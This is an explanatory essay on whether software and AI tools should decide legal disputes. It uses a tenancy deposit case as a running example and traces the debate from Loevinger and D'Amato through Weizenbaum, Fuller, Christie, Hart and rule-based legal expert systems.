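# Can AI Tools Resolve Legal Conflicts? The Case for Keeping Disputes with Lawyers, Officials and Citizens

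## Who resolves a legal dispute, and at what stages

A legal dispute, or legal conflict, is a disagreement between parties over legal rights, duties or the meaning of the law. Judges settle some of these disputes, but the parties themselves, mediators, arbitrators and public officials settle many more. Since 1949, lawyers and computer scientists have debated whether software could take over some of this work. Some argue that in a democracy people must resolve legal disputes and may not hand the task to a machine. Others argue that automated tools can support legal decisions and replace some of them. The debate has become practical with the spread of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions and draft documents.

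Legal disputes are common. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) reports that every EU member state averages at least one new court or other legal case a year per 100 inhabitants, and that Denmark averages about 40. It also reports that roughly two-thirds of people in the United States have some kind of legal conflict over four years.

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* describes three steps that come before a dispute: a person notices an injury ("naming"), holds somebody responsible for it ("blaming") and asks for a remedy ("claiming"). Under the definition in Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, the dispute begins when the other side rejects the claim in whole or in part. It becomes a civil legal dispute when it concerns rights or resources that a court could grant or deny.

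### How a dispute ends

Suppose that Hannah Doyle rents a flat in England from Colin Marsh. She pays a deposit of £1,175, the average in 2024/25 according to *What 2025 taught us about deposit disputes* (Bastin, 2025). Bastin is director of resolution at the Tenancy Deposit Scheme, one of three approved bodies that protect tenants' deposits. Doyle moves out after two years, and Marsh wants to keep £620: £500 to replace the bedroom carpet, which he laid just before she arrived and which now has a dark mark, and £120 for cleaning. Doyle replies that the mark is ordinary wear and that she left the flat as clean as she found it.

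The two of them may agree without involving anyone else. Marsh might accept £200 and drop the rest. Most tenancies end without a formal decision. Bastin counted 46,950 adjudicated cases in the year to March 2025, about 1% of deposits.

If the parties cannot agree alone, a mediator can help them talk but cannot impose a result. Similarly, in Switzerland, a conciliation authority hears tenancy disputes, with a chair and equal numbers of members representing landlords and tenants, under the *Swiss Civil Procedure Code* (2008), in droit-bilingue.ch's edition. If the parties still disagree, the claimant has 30 days to go to court, according to droit-bilingue.ch. English schemes also try for agreement first. In the Tenancy Deposit Scheme's early resolution service, the parties settled 42% of disputes without an adjudicator, by the scheme's own figures in Property118's *Tenancy Deposit Scheme claims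 it is helping landlords and tenants* (2026).

If that fails, the dispute can go to adjudication, in which a third party hears both sides and gives a decision with reasons. Arbitration is adjudication by a private decider whom the parties have agreed to accept. English deposit schemes offer a free service that looks much like arbitration. The British government's *Tenancy deposit protection* explains that both parties must agree to use the service and that the decision is then final. But The Deposit Protection Service's *A Guide to Tenancy Deposits, Disputes and Damages* states that the process is neither mediation nor arbitration.

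Public officials decide other disputes under statutory powers. England's Housing Ombudsman, for instance, handles complaints from social housing tenants. If Doyle or Marsh refuses the scheme's service, or if Marsh never protected the deposit, the dispute can go to a county court judge. A court judgment binds the losing party whether or not they accepted the judge.

These routes overlap. In *Innovations in the Housing Sector* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), a speech he gave as Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice), Sir Geoffrey Vos listed four courts and tribunals and five ombudsman or redress services for property disputes, with another ombudsman to come. The same landlord and tenant can be before two of these bodies at once.

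### From claim to appeal

A dispute that the parties do not settle passes through seven stages: the claim, fact-finding, the choice of a rule, its application, the reasons, enforcement and appeal. In practice the order is less strict, because an adjudicator needs some rule in mind before she can tell which facts matter. The NRLA's *Essential evidence in a tenancy deposit dispute*, advice from a landlords' association, lists the adjudicator's questions in much the same order: what the claim is for, what the tenant had to do, whether she failed to do it, and what loss followed.

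Marsh begins by making the claim. Only he and Doyle can supply their knowledge of the flat and their own view of whether £620 is worth a fight. A lawyer turns a client's story into a demand that the law recognises, but few people would pay a lawyer over a sum like this. Vos said that people without lawyers usually arrive in court with loose papers in carrier bags and struggle to turn them into a coherent claim. Court officials or scheme staff receive the papers and hold the parties to the deadlines.

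The next stage is fact-finding. The deposit remains Doyle's money until Marsh shows a right to it, so Marsh has the burden of proving his claim on the balance of probability (more likely than not). The Deposit Protection Service expects to see the tenancy agreement, reports from the start and end of the tenancy, dated photographs and invoices. Its adjudicators do not visit the property or meet the parties, and may not build a case for either side. Lay citizens take part at this stage as witnesses. An inventory clerk recorded the state of the carpet, and a friend of Doyle's helped her scrub the kitchen. In court, they would testify in person, lawyers would question them, and a judge or, in some trials, a jury would decide whom to believe. Marsh can prove that the carpet was new and unmarked when Doyle moved in, but he has no record of how clean the flat was, so his £120 cleaning claim fails.

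The adjudicator then has to decide which rule applies. Doyle's agreement might require her to return the flat "in good condition", which seems to favour Marsh. But a landlord cannot charge for fair wear and tear, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, defined by the tenant's reasonable use and the ordinary operation of natural forces. He also cannot claim for "betterment", meaning a flat in a better state than the one he let. The Deposit Protection Service advises landlords against clauses that demand professional cleaning however dirty the flat was at the start. Legislators shaped the rule by writing statutes, judges by interpreting them, and the parties by signing a contract. Lawyers, if there are any, argue over which of these governs. Scheme adjudicators use established legal principles, but precedent does not bind them as it binds courts.

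The rule is harder to apply than to state. It may be unclear, for example, whether a dark mark on a bedroom carpet after two years is the result of "reasonable" use. Legal theorists use the term "open texture" for the unavoidable vagueness of general rules in cases that their makers did not foresee. Adjudicators consider the length of the tenancy, the number and age of the occupants and the original quality of the item. They might have to accept light marks on a carpet as unavoidable, whereas a nail-varnish spill or an iron burn can leave the tenant liable. Real disputes depend on this distinction, including one over £420 for damage to a property's interior decoration, which Loc (2026) reported in *Deposit dispute highlights wear and tear challenges*.

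Suppose the adjudicator finds that somebody spilled something, and that the mark is damage. Marsh still does not get £500, because he lost a carpet that was two years old. The Deposit Protection Service sets out the calculation for a carpet with an average useful life of five years:

- remaining life: 5 − 2 = 3 years
- loss of value per year: £500 ÷ 5 = £100
- Doyle's share: 3 × £100 = £300

A calculator can do the arithmetic, but it cannot determine whether the mark was damage or whether five years is a fair lifespan for this carpet. The scheme also says that the method will not suit every case.

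In some countries, lay people help apply legal rules. A Swedish rent tribunal normally has a legally trained chair and two other members, under the *Lag om ändring i lagen (1973:188) om arrendenämnder och hyresnämnder* (2024), published in Svensk författningssamling, Sweden's official statute book. One of the two must know rental property management well, and in housing cases the other must know the circumstances of residential tenants.

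Next the adjudicator gives her reasons, explaining to Marsh why he receives £300 instead of the £620 he asked for, and to Doyle why she loses anything. Judges give longer reasons, which guide later cases. Jurors usually announce a verdict without explaining it.

Enforcement is easy in this example because a scheme already holds the money. It pays £300 to Marsh and £875 to Doyle. After a court judgment, the loser has to pay, and if he refuses, the winner can ask court officers to collect.

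Either party may want to appeal, but the deposit schemes limit contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and the reasons for it. A scheme may reopen a case only if it broke its own procedural rules or overlooked evidence. Any other challenge has to go to court, where lawyers look for an error in the first decision and a judge rules on whether it matters.

### Four degrees of delegation

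Delegation means handing a decision, formally or in practice, to someone or something other than the authorised decider. Software can be involved in the Doyle case to four degrees.

At the lowest degree, the tool only provides information. Doyle asks a website whether a landlord may charge for a worn carpet, then decides for herself what to do. JusticeBot, which Westermann (2023) built for disputes between landlords and tenants, works this way. By the time he described it, people had used it more than 17,000 times to prepare for a negotiation or find their way through the legal process.

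A drafting tool goes further by writing Doyle's reply to Marsh, or the adjudicator's decision for her to correct and sign. Tenants already use such tools. Property managers and adjudicators increasingly receive polished, AI-written challenges to deductions, according to Property Industry Eye's *AI meets inventory reports*. *Access to housing justice* (Runyon, 2025) describes Depositron, a tool that helps New York tenants recover deposits that landlords withhold illegally. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London man who had an AI model draft his case against a rent increase. A property tribunal decided the case and cut his rent by about $279 a month. Drafting for the adjudicator is more delicate than drafting for a party. The EU's AI Act reflects this by classing certain tools for judges as high-risk, but not those that lawyers or citizens use,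 as Kieslich and colleagues note.

Informing and drafting are both forms of decision support, because a person still makes the decision. At the next degree, the decision is automated, meaning that it takes effect without a person having judged the case. Software reads the photographs and the reports and awards Marsh £300, and the scheme pays him unless one of the parties asks for a review within, say, fourteen days. A human adjudicator opens the file only if a party asks for a review. Her power to change the result is a form of human oversight, a term for arrangements that let a person understand, check, change or stop what an AI system does.

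At the highest degree the tool decides alone. The scheme pays out on the software's award, and Doyle has no person to turn to.

The degree of delegation can differ from one stage to the next. A scheme might let software calculate the £300 unaided but leave the question of damage to a person. The formal arrangement also doesn't always match what happens in practice. An adjudicator who signs every draft without reading it has in fact delegated her decisions, even though her name is on them.

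### The arguments on each side

People who object to delegation rely on four separate arguments. Someone can accept one of them and reject the others.

The competence argument is that software cannot do the work of deciding a dispute. Judging whether Doyle used the carpet reasonably, or whether her friend is telling the truth, requires an understanding of language, people and ordinary life. Producing text that resembles a judgment does not show that a program has this understanding.

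The participation argument is that people must take part in resolving their own disputes. Fuller (1978) developed this idea into a theory of what adjudication is in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*. Doyle and Marsh are entitled to put their case to someone who can understand it and respond. An award made without that chance would be inadequate even if the sum were right.

The authority argument is that only accountable public decision-makers may bind citizens. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt gives an independent court the last word on what the law means, and the court closes a dispute after both sides have argued it. Her account helps explain legitimacy, which gives a decision a claim to be obeyed even by people who think it wrong. A software company lacks the standing to make decisions with that claim.

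The responsibility argument is that someone must answer for the result. If Doyle wrongly loses £300, a person should have to explain the mistake and take the blame. This argument is stronger in criminal trials. The Cobb County Courier's *AI is showing up in court cases* argues that only human jurors can grapple with the moral weight of finding someone guilty.

Supporters of automation reply that the tools widen access, by helping tenants who cannot afford a lawyer within minutes, and save time, by clearing a scheme's queue. They add that the tools treat like cases alike, so two tenants with the same carpet claim need not receive different awards because they had different adjudicators. There is also some evidence that the tools are capable. In studies cited in *Roles AI Is and Should Be Playing in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that compared language models with human mediators, the models received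 high ratings for their choice of intervention and their wording.

Many on this side would still set limits. A commentary in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, suggested using algorithms for consumer complaints and breaches of contract but not for child custody or criminal offences, and giving the public a large say in where to draw the line. Vos was sure that many property disputes could be suitable for a machine to decide. But he said that whether a machine should decide on someone's right to stay in their home was a question for society, and a more urgent one than many people imagine.

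## The first proposals for computer judges and the first objections, 1949 to 1978

The debate over computer judges began when Loevinger (1949), a Minneapolis lawyer, asked in *Jurimetrics* why people shouldn't build a machine to decide lawsuits. He thought existing computers could handle as many variables as a lawsuit contains, and that the obstacle was legal language. Scientists can feed a machine numbers and symbols, but lawyers have only words such as "negligence", "due care" and "reasonable", which he considered too vague to compute with.

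He also believed that judges choose a legal term such as "negligent" after they have reached the result. He compared this to the old custom of judges putting on a black cap to pronounce a death sentence they had already decided on. A machine that was given the word "negligent" would therefore already have the answer. In the deposit dispute between Hannah Doyle and Colin Marsh, the word "damage" would give the answer in the same way.

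Loevinger raised the idea of a computer judge to embarrass formalists, not because he wanted one. Formalists hold that judges decide strictly by the legal rules, and if that were true, a machine could do it. He agreed more with the legal realists, who hold that judges also respond to fairness, policy and sympathy, but he complained that they too speculated without gathering evidence. He wanted lawyers to take up "jurimetrics", his word for the scientific investigation of legal problems. His research questions included how reliably cross-examination tests testimony, which statistics best summarise a judge's behaviour, and whether the law of negligence deters careless conduct. He cited a report that New York had kept statistics on its judges for a few years and then stopped because the results disconcerted the judges.

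In the 1960s, researchers looked for patterns in past judgments that would let them predict the next one. They could cite Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, who had defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Under that definition, a program that predicts judgments accurately has captured the law. Loevinger (1961) spoke about science and prediction to an American Bar Association committee in *Jurimetrics*, an address that reused his earlier title. The journal Law and Contemporary Problems then published a special issue, *Jurimetrics* (1963), which included Joseph Spengler's article "Machine-Made Justice". In the issue's *Foreword* (1963), Hans Baade wrote that researchers had concentrated on electronic storage and retrieval of legal texts, symbolic logic, and the behavioural analysis of decisions. Prediction grew out of behavioural analysis.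 A researcher records the facts and results of many past cases, looks for combinations of facts that go with a win, and applies the pattern to a new case.

However, a correct prediction can be worthless as a judgment. Verheij's *A Second Coffeehouse Conversation on the Van den Herik Test* gives a much later example from the European Court of Human Rights. An AI system correctly predicted 14 of 23 decisions in February 2021. Someone who said "violation" every time, without opening a file, would have been right in 18. Nobody would accept those guesses as rulings, because they were made without considering the cases.

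### D'Amato's computer judge

In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977), a law professor at Northwestern University, considered using computers to replace judges rather than just predict their decisions. He presented the idea as a thought experiment, assuming that existing law contains an answer to every case, however hard, and that the computer always gives the same decision on the same facts. These assumptions let him ask what society would gain and lose if judges had no discretion.

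His computer would work from past cases. A team of legal researchers would read a jurisdiction's reported decisions and enter the relevant facts, perhaps fifty per case. They would record the result as +1 if the plaintiff (the person suing) had won and −1 if the defendant had. The program would then use regression, a statistical method, to weight each fact so that the weighted facts matched the past results as closely as possible.

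When a lawyer typed in the facts of a new case, the program would return a score. The plaintiff wins if the score is positive and the defendant wins if it is negative. A score near zero means the precedents are divided. Suppose the records contain ten deposit disputes with the same facts as Marsh's claim, and the landlord won eight of them. Based on these cases alone, the best-fitting score is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6, so Marsh wins.

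This method avoids part of Loevinger's difficulty, because the team enters facts such as "personal physical injury" instead of legal labels such as "tort" (a civil wrong). But the team takes those facts from the judges' written opinions. D'Amato welcomed this because it filters out details like the colour of the plaintiff's eyes. If Loevinger was right that judges choose their words to fit a result, they may also choose which facts to report, and the computer would then be working from that selection.

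People would still have to find the facts, because D'Amato could foresee no computer that could tell whether a witness was lying. He was also willing to let people decide mixed questions, such as whether a driver was negligent. In the Doyle case, a person would decide whether she had used the carpet reasonably and then type in the answer. The computer would therefore do less than the article's title suggests.

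He would also have started with narrow questions, such as which court should hear a case and which state's law applies. Lawsuits over these points cost a lot, and a party with a weak case gains by prolonging them. He ruled out small claims as a starting point because they usually turn on disputed facts. He thought criminal cases would be the worst choice, partly because American juries can acquit a defendant in defiance of the law, which a computer could not do.

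D'Amato argued that computer judges would decide cases quickly and cheaply. Both sides could type in the facts they hoped to prove, see the same result, and drop a hopeless case before trial. The computer would store every precedent, whereas a judge may lose track of them. Its decisions would also not depend on a litigant's race, wealth or deferential manner. He was too confident about this last point when he wrote that computers have no bias unless somebody programs it in. His computer would take its weights from past judgments, so if courts had favoured landlords for decades, its scores would favour them too, even though nobody had entered a party's wealth or class.

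He also listed four drawbacks. The most serious for lawyers was that case law would stop changing, because the computer would only repeat the pattern of earlier cases. In a 1965 case that D'Amato discussed, Wisconsin's Supreme Court abandoned a long line of precedents and let a passenger sue under Wisconsin law after a car accident in Nebraska, whose own law would probably have barred the claim. A computer built on the earlier cases would have applied Nebraska law. D'Amato replied that legislators can change the rules, and do so for the future, while a court that changes them harms someone who relied on the old ones.

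He also proposed two safeguards. A higher court could review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and a judge could have the final word where public policy was at stake. The first would have missed the Wisconsin case, because consistent precedents produce a score far from zero. The second turns the computer judge into what D'Amato called a "combination computer-judge system", in which a person can overrule the machine.

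The other drawbacks troubled him less. Some areas of law would become dull for the people who taught and practised them, which he thought unimportant. Litigants might feel dehumanised, but he expected little of this as long as people still argued over the facts before a jury. A computer that could not empathise might reach bizarre results once it moved beyond procedure, so he wanted to go slowly and keep a supreme court.

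### What does a judge know that a computer cannot be told?

D'Amato took the worry about empathy from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed computer systems that would treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled and wrote a book arguing that computers should not do such work.

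John McCarthy, who led the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, had asked what a judge knows that a computer cannot be told. The question implies that there is nothing, because programmers can put into a machine whatever judges can put into words. Weizenbaum (1976), in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, answered by distinguishing deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can automate, from choosing, which depends on judgment and so draws on emotion and on a human life. Because a computer has no body and no fear of death, he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human affairs. He also argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers became able to perform them.

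McCarthy reviewed the book harshly and took one of its main points to be that computers can never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied having said so. He had written that he saw no limit, in principle, to the intelligence a computer could reach, but he maintained that computers should not perform some tasks.

McCarthy saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that cutting into the brain's frontal lobes also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient and even the surgeon. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) followed within days. A member of MIT's AI laboratory praised McCarthy's review in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), which he sent to McCarthy,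 but found important concerns beneath the book's harsh and sometimes shrill accusations.

The exchange matters for legal disputes because it separates the claim that a computer cannot judge a case from the claim that it should not. The first claim is a prediction that can be tested, and a capable enough computer would refute it. Someone can still hold the second however good computers become, so test results can't settle it.

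Weizenbaum did not always separate the objection that computers cannot judge from the objection that they should not. He wrote that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise. That objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer, but his comparison with brain surgery would apply even to a machine that got every case right. Doyle might accept that £300 is the correct deduction and still object that a machine had processed her like an item on a conveyor belt.

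Later writers took up the same distinction. In a 1991 lecture in Leiden, as Verheij recounts, Jaap van den Herik proposed a test: a computer whose legal advice contains no mistakes over three months counts as a judge, whatever anyone thinks about it. Under this test, ability is enough. Schmidt, a professor of law and information technology, accepted as a working hypothesis that computers can adjudicate and then asked whether they ought to. Van den Herik still saw obstacles to computers' ability to judge, including vague legal terms, which Loevinger had complained about more than forty years earlier. Today's language models accept ordinary sentences, so lawyers no longer have to turn a case into symbols, but words such as "reasonable" still have an open texture.

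D'Amato thought that Weizenbaum had ignored costs. Most people could not afford a psychotherapist, so their alternative to a machine was no therapy. D'Amato argued that anyone who wanted to forbid the machine should have to show that it did considerable harm. This argument is strong where people would otherwise get no help. He admitted that it did not apply as simply to courts, because the parties do not pay the judge. They do pay for lawyers and delay, though, and he based his own proposal on those costs. Weizenbaum presented his fear about patients' view of themselves as a belief that others might reject, and he cited no study of patients to support it in his reply.

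### Fuller and the right to be heard

According to the participation argument, a litigant judged by a machine would lose her part in the decision, even if the machine decided correctly. Lon Fuller circulated a first draft of his version at Harvard in 1957, and the article appeared in December 1978. Fuller wrote about courts, but his reasoning can be applied to software.

Fuller began with the different ways people take part in decisions that affect them. The parties to a contract negotiate, and citizens in an election vote. In adjudication, a party presents proofs and reasoned arguments, and an institution guarantees the chance to do so. This guarantee distinguishes adjudication from other kinds of persuasion. A campaigner may argue with voters, but nobody would condemn a voter who fell asleep in front of the television as they would a judge who slept through a lawyer's argument. A judge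 at a livestock fair does not adjudicate in Fuller's sense, however impartial she is, because her job does not require her to hear anyone.

Fuller derived the other features of adjudication from this starting point. If a party is to present arguments, somebody impartial must hear them. Since argument is the party's only way to influence the result, the hearing is a farce if the decider does not even claim to decide rationally. The decider must therefore be able to defend the decision on general grounds. Nobody asks this of a farmer who trades potatoes for onions, because the trade only has to suit both sides. Doyle, by contrast, claims a right to her deposit, and so appeals to a principle that somebody can use to test her claim.

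The same reasoning led Fuller to exclude some problems from adjudication. A collector named Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne and more about another picture, so each choice changes all the others. Fuller called such problems "polycentric", or many-centred, and compared them to a spider's web, in which pulling one strand shifts the tension everywhere. The museums' lawyers would have no clear issue to argue. Fuller thought negotiation or a manager's decision would suit these problems better.

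A computer that traced thousands of such effects at once could help the museums negotiate or help a manager choose. It would not fully answer Fuller's objection, which was also about whether the people affected could argue their case. When a court sets the price of aluminium, for example, each possible price affects a different group of people, so the court cannot tell in advance whom it should hear. A faster computer would not give those people a meaningful chance to argue.

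Fuller added that almost every case has some polycentric element, which matters for software that decides many small disputes. If a deposit scheme programmed in a carpet life of seven years instead of five, Doyle's share of the £500 carpet would rise from £300 to about £357, and the awards in thousands of other cases would change too. Landlords may respond by buying cheaper carpets or raising rents, and Doyle's hearing is a poor place to argue about those effects. Fuller thought that courts could revise precedents to take account of such effects as new cases revealed them, and that a strict reading of precedent would leave fewer problems suitable for adjudication. D'Amato's frozen precedents would have had this result.

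Software that receives and answers arguments might satisfy Fuller, but D'Amato's computer would not, because it accepts facts and has no place for an argument about the rule itself. If Doyle wanted to argue that "good condition" must allow for two years of ordinary living, she could not enter that argument, and the computer would reply with a number rather than a reason. D'Amato was happy to do without some of these arguments, which he called "almost medievally intractable".

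A language model is a harder case, since it can take in Doyle's argument in her own words and write an answer. Fuller defined adjudication by what the parties may do and derived the judge's role from that. His definition does not expressly require a human judge. On this reading, software could qualify, provided everyone is guaranteed a chance to argue, a good argument can change the result, and the stated reasons are the ones that produced it.

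The last two conditions are hard to meet. A system might set the award at £300 from the photographs and only then write a polite paragraph about Doyle's argument, which would make her hearing the farce that Fuller described. Researchers can check for this in part by running the same file with and without her argument and comparing the awards, and tests of language models as judges since 2023 are also relevant. Fuller's theory does not by itself rule out software judges, so someone who would still reject software that met all the conditions has to rely on the competence argument or the authority argument.

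### Christie and the theft of conflicts

In *Conflicts as Property* (1977), the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie made a more radical case for participation. He held that a conflict belongs to the people in it, and he thought modern societies had too few conflicts. He valued them because they give people a reason to take part in something that matters to them, and give their neighbours a chance to discuss what the rules should be.

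Christie's main example was the criminal trial. He believed that the victim loses twice, first when the offender harms her and again when the state takes over the case and leaves her no part in it. In a later chapter, *Participatory justice*, he suggested that participation may be more important than solutions. Fuller valued participation because it lets reasoned argument shape the decision, but for Christie it could be worth having even if the decision came out the same. He could therefore object to software that satisfied Fuller completely. Even if a program heard Doyle and Marsh, answered every point and reached a sound award, they would still have lost the chance to work out the dispute between themselves.

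But Christie made his accusation against people. He said the state steals conflicts and professionals carry out the theft. His argument therefore supports keeping disputes with citizens, but not with lawyers or officials. It may even count in favour of some software. If Doyle uses a drafting tool to write her own letter to Marsh, she keeps her dispute instead of handing it to a lawyer. But if a company's program runs the whole process and announces the award, the company has taken the dispute from both of them, much as Christie said the state does.

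Replacing a computer program with a person does not guarantee the parties a real part in the process, because people can take a conflict away from them too. In *Are conflicts property?*, Wood and Suzuki (2020) examined restorative conferences, where victims, offenders and members of the community discuss a crime and how to repair the harm. Supporters often cite Christie to justify these conferences, but Wood and Suzuki suggest that, in most English-speaking countries, the conferences have many of the faults he found in courts.

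Treating conflicts as property also raises a difficulty, because owners can give away what they own. If the conflict belongs to Doyle and Marsh, they should be free to hand it to an arbitrator, and it is not obvious why a program should be different. Christie could answer that their neighbours have a stake in it too. That answer has some force after a burglary or an assault, when a whole street may want to discuss what happened, but much less when the dispute is about a mark on a bedroom carpet. In private disputes over money, his argument supports the parties' right to refuse software but gives the state little reason to forbid it.

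### Parties who would rather have a result

Many people in a dispute don't want to take part in resolving it. They just want their money or an end to the matter. D'Amato thought that the man in the street would prefer "cheap and prompt" decisions to right ones, at least on questions of procedure. He pointed to Dickens's *Bleak House*, in which a lawsuit goes on until it has used up everything the parties were fighting over. He had no survey to support this claim, and researchers didn't run experiments on whether people find AI judges fair until decades later. He also made an exception for a person on trial for his life, for whom a right decision always seemed preferable to a cheap or quick one.

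For a dispute like Doyle's, the claim is plausible. If Marsh has to take two days off work to argue about £620, he may lose more in wages than he could win. If a scheme paid him £300 by the end of the week, he would not feel that anyone had stolen his conflict.

This is a better reply to Christie than to Fuller. Christie thought that participation might matter more than the solution, and a party who wants only the solution disagrees with him directly. Fuller asked only for a guaranteed opportunity to participate, and he noted that a litigant may choose to offer no argument, so Marsh could send in his invoice, say nothing further and wait for the decision.

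Still, one party's chance to argue takes up the other's time. D'Amato complained that in procedural lawsuits, a party with a weak case can keep arguing, and the other side must argue back until it gives up. If Marsh wants an automated decision by Friday and Doyle wants a person to hear her, the scheme can't satisfy both.

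## Legal rules as programs and disputes settled online, 1980 to 2010

D'Amato's computer judge would have drawn its answers from past judgments, but in the 1980s a group at Imperial College London started from statutes. A statute resembles a program in some ways, since it defines terms and sets out what follows when certain conditions hold. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how the group turned most of the Act into rules that a computer could run.

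They chose the British Nationality Act 1981, which came into force on 1 January 1983 and created several new classes of citizenship. The act was fairly self-contained, and so new that no court decisions had complicated its meaning. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in July and August 1983 without a lawyer's help. The group estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules. Its demonstration version ran about 150 rules on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

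### One clause and one case

Section 1(1) of the act covers children born in the United Kingdom since it came into force. Such a child is British if, when the birth takes place, at least one parent is a British citizen or has settled in the country. The group wrote this in Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. In simplified form, the rule is:

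```
X becomes a British citizen on date D, under section 1(1),
  IF   X's place of birth is the UK
  AND  X's date of birth is D
  AND  D is 1 January 1983 or later
  AND  P is a parent of X
  AND  on date D, P is a British citizen or has settled in the UK
```

The letters stand for any person or date. Prolog works backwards from the conclusion, trying to establish each condition in turn from another rule, from a stored fact or by asking the user.

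Sergot and colleagues showed this with a boy called Peter. The user asks whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984, and enters that he was born in the UK on 3 May 1983. Peter was born after the act took effect, so the program moves on to his parents, and the user names William as the father. The program has no record of whether William was a citizen in May 1983, so it tries other rules and reaches section 11(1). This section gave British citizenship to people who, just before the act took effect, held the older citizenship "of the United Kingdom and Colonies" and had the right to live in the UK. The user confirms that William met both conditions, so William was British when Peter was born, and Peter became British at birth. The program then checks that Peter is alive and has not renounced or lost his citizenship, and returns the result that he is a citizen under section 1(1).

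During the exchange the user can type "why" to see which rule depends on the answer to a question, and afterwards "how" to see the chain of rules behind the result. Unlike D'Amato's computer, which would have returned only a score, this program gives the reasons that produced its answer. But if Peter thought that "settled" ought to mean something else, he could not argue the point with the program.

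### Where the program stops

The act does not define phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The group had the program treat such a condition as met and attach it to the answer, so that a person is a citizen *if* he is of good character. An official still has to judge his character. The group dealt with ministerial discretion in a similar way. One clause lets the Secretary of State extend a time limit from twelve months to six years in special circumstances. The program has one rule for the ordinary limit and another that applies only if the minister has decided to extend it.

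Missing information caused a subtler problem. The act treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog usually treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, a simple version of the rule cannot prove that either qualifies, so it concludes that neither does and denies the baby citizenship, contrary to the act. The group avoided this by having the program ask the user directly about the parents' status, and only once somebody had identified both.

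That repair exposed a gap in the act. If the parents turned up years later and neither had qualified, the program would withdraw the child's citizenship. The act made no provision for this situation, which its drafters seem not to have foreseen. A legislator or a court has to fill such a gap, even when a programmer finds it. In January 1984 the group demonstrated the program to Home Office officials who had worked on the act, and the officials remarked that such programs could help with drafting.

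The group had tried only to apply written rules to individual cases, and said it had not attempted "the broad and much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning".

### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already explained why some cases are hard to handle this way. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes a car, but it is less clear whether it excludes a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart wrote that a general word has a "core" of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of rules their open texture.

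Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra. Logic shows that the rule bans a toy car if a toy car counts as a vehicle, but in Hart's words it is "silent on how to classify particulars". Somebody has to take responsibility for the classification. Similarly, deduction cannot show whether the dark mark on Marsh's carpet is fair wear and tear.

A programmer might try to solve the problem by defining "vehicle". Hart described a judge who defines it by three features of an ordinary car: people use it on land, it can carry a person, and it moves under its own power. A computer could apply that definition, but the rule would then ban a child's electric car from the park and allow bicycles, whether or not anyone wanted that. Hart objected that the judge had presented a choice as logic and ignored its social consequences.

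*H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues that Hart's case for judges' discretion was mainly a policy argument, that people should apply rules in a way that leaves room for discretion, rather than a claim about the nature of language. On that reading, a machine with a perfect grasp of English would not help much, because somebody must still decide what the park rule ought to cover.

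Fuller thought that even the core was less secure than Hart supposed. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. A program that encoded the rule and the fact "a truck is a vehicle" would classify the memorial as prohibited.

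Fuller's example shows that a clear word can give a silly result, but not that this happens often. Schauer notes that Hart was answering legal realists who drew their picture of law from difficult appeals. One realist, Karl Llewellyn, admitted that litigated cases resemble the whole body of disputes about as much as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" resembles normal life. Schauer also reads the debate as being about how formal law should be, and legal systems can differ on that. A tax office might accept an occasional silly result in return for predictable rules, so a program would suit it better than it would suit a family court.

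### Does encoding a rule already interpret it?

Philip Leith, a computer scientist who moved to a law school, attacked the Imperial College approach in 1986. In a retrospective, *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) quoted the citizenship rule and objected that its makers had "gutted" legislation that people must interpret in a social setting. If he is right, the programmer interprets a rule in encoding it, and the computer applies that interpretation.

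The rule for abandoned babies supports him. The act treats such a baby as meeting the conditions of section 1(1), which suggests citizenship from birth. Sadri's version starts citizenship on the day someone finds the baby, because the date of birth may be unknown. Sergot and colleagues called this a reasonable approximation and said they could easily have coded the other reading. But they had to code one, and a user who didn't read the rules would assume the act itself set the starting date they had chosen.

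Leith also argued that law is "agonistic", meaning that legal positions develop by confronting each other. He and John Morison had interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules. One told them that success in almost every case depended on the judge. Leith found it ludicrous to imagine two opponents in court, each waving a computer printout with the conclusion that she should win.

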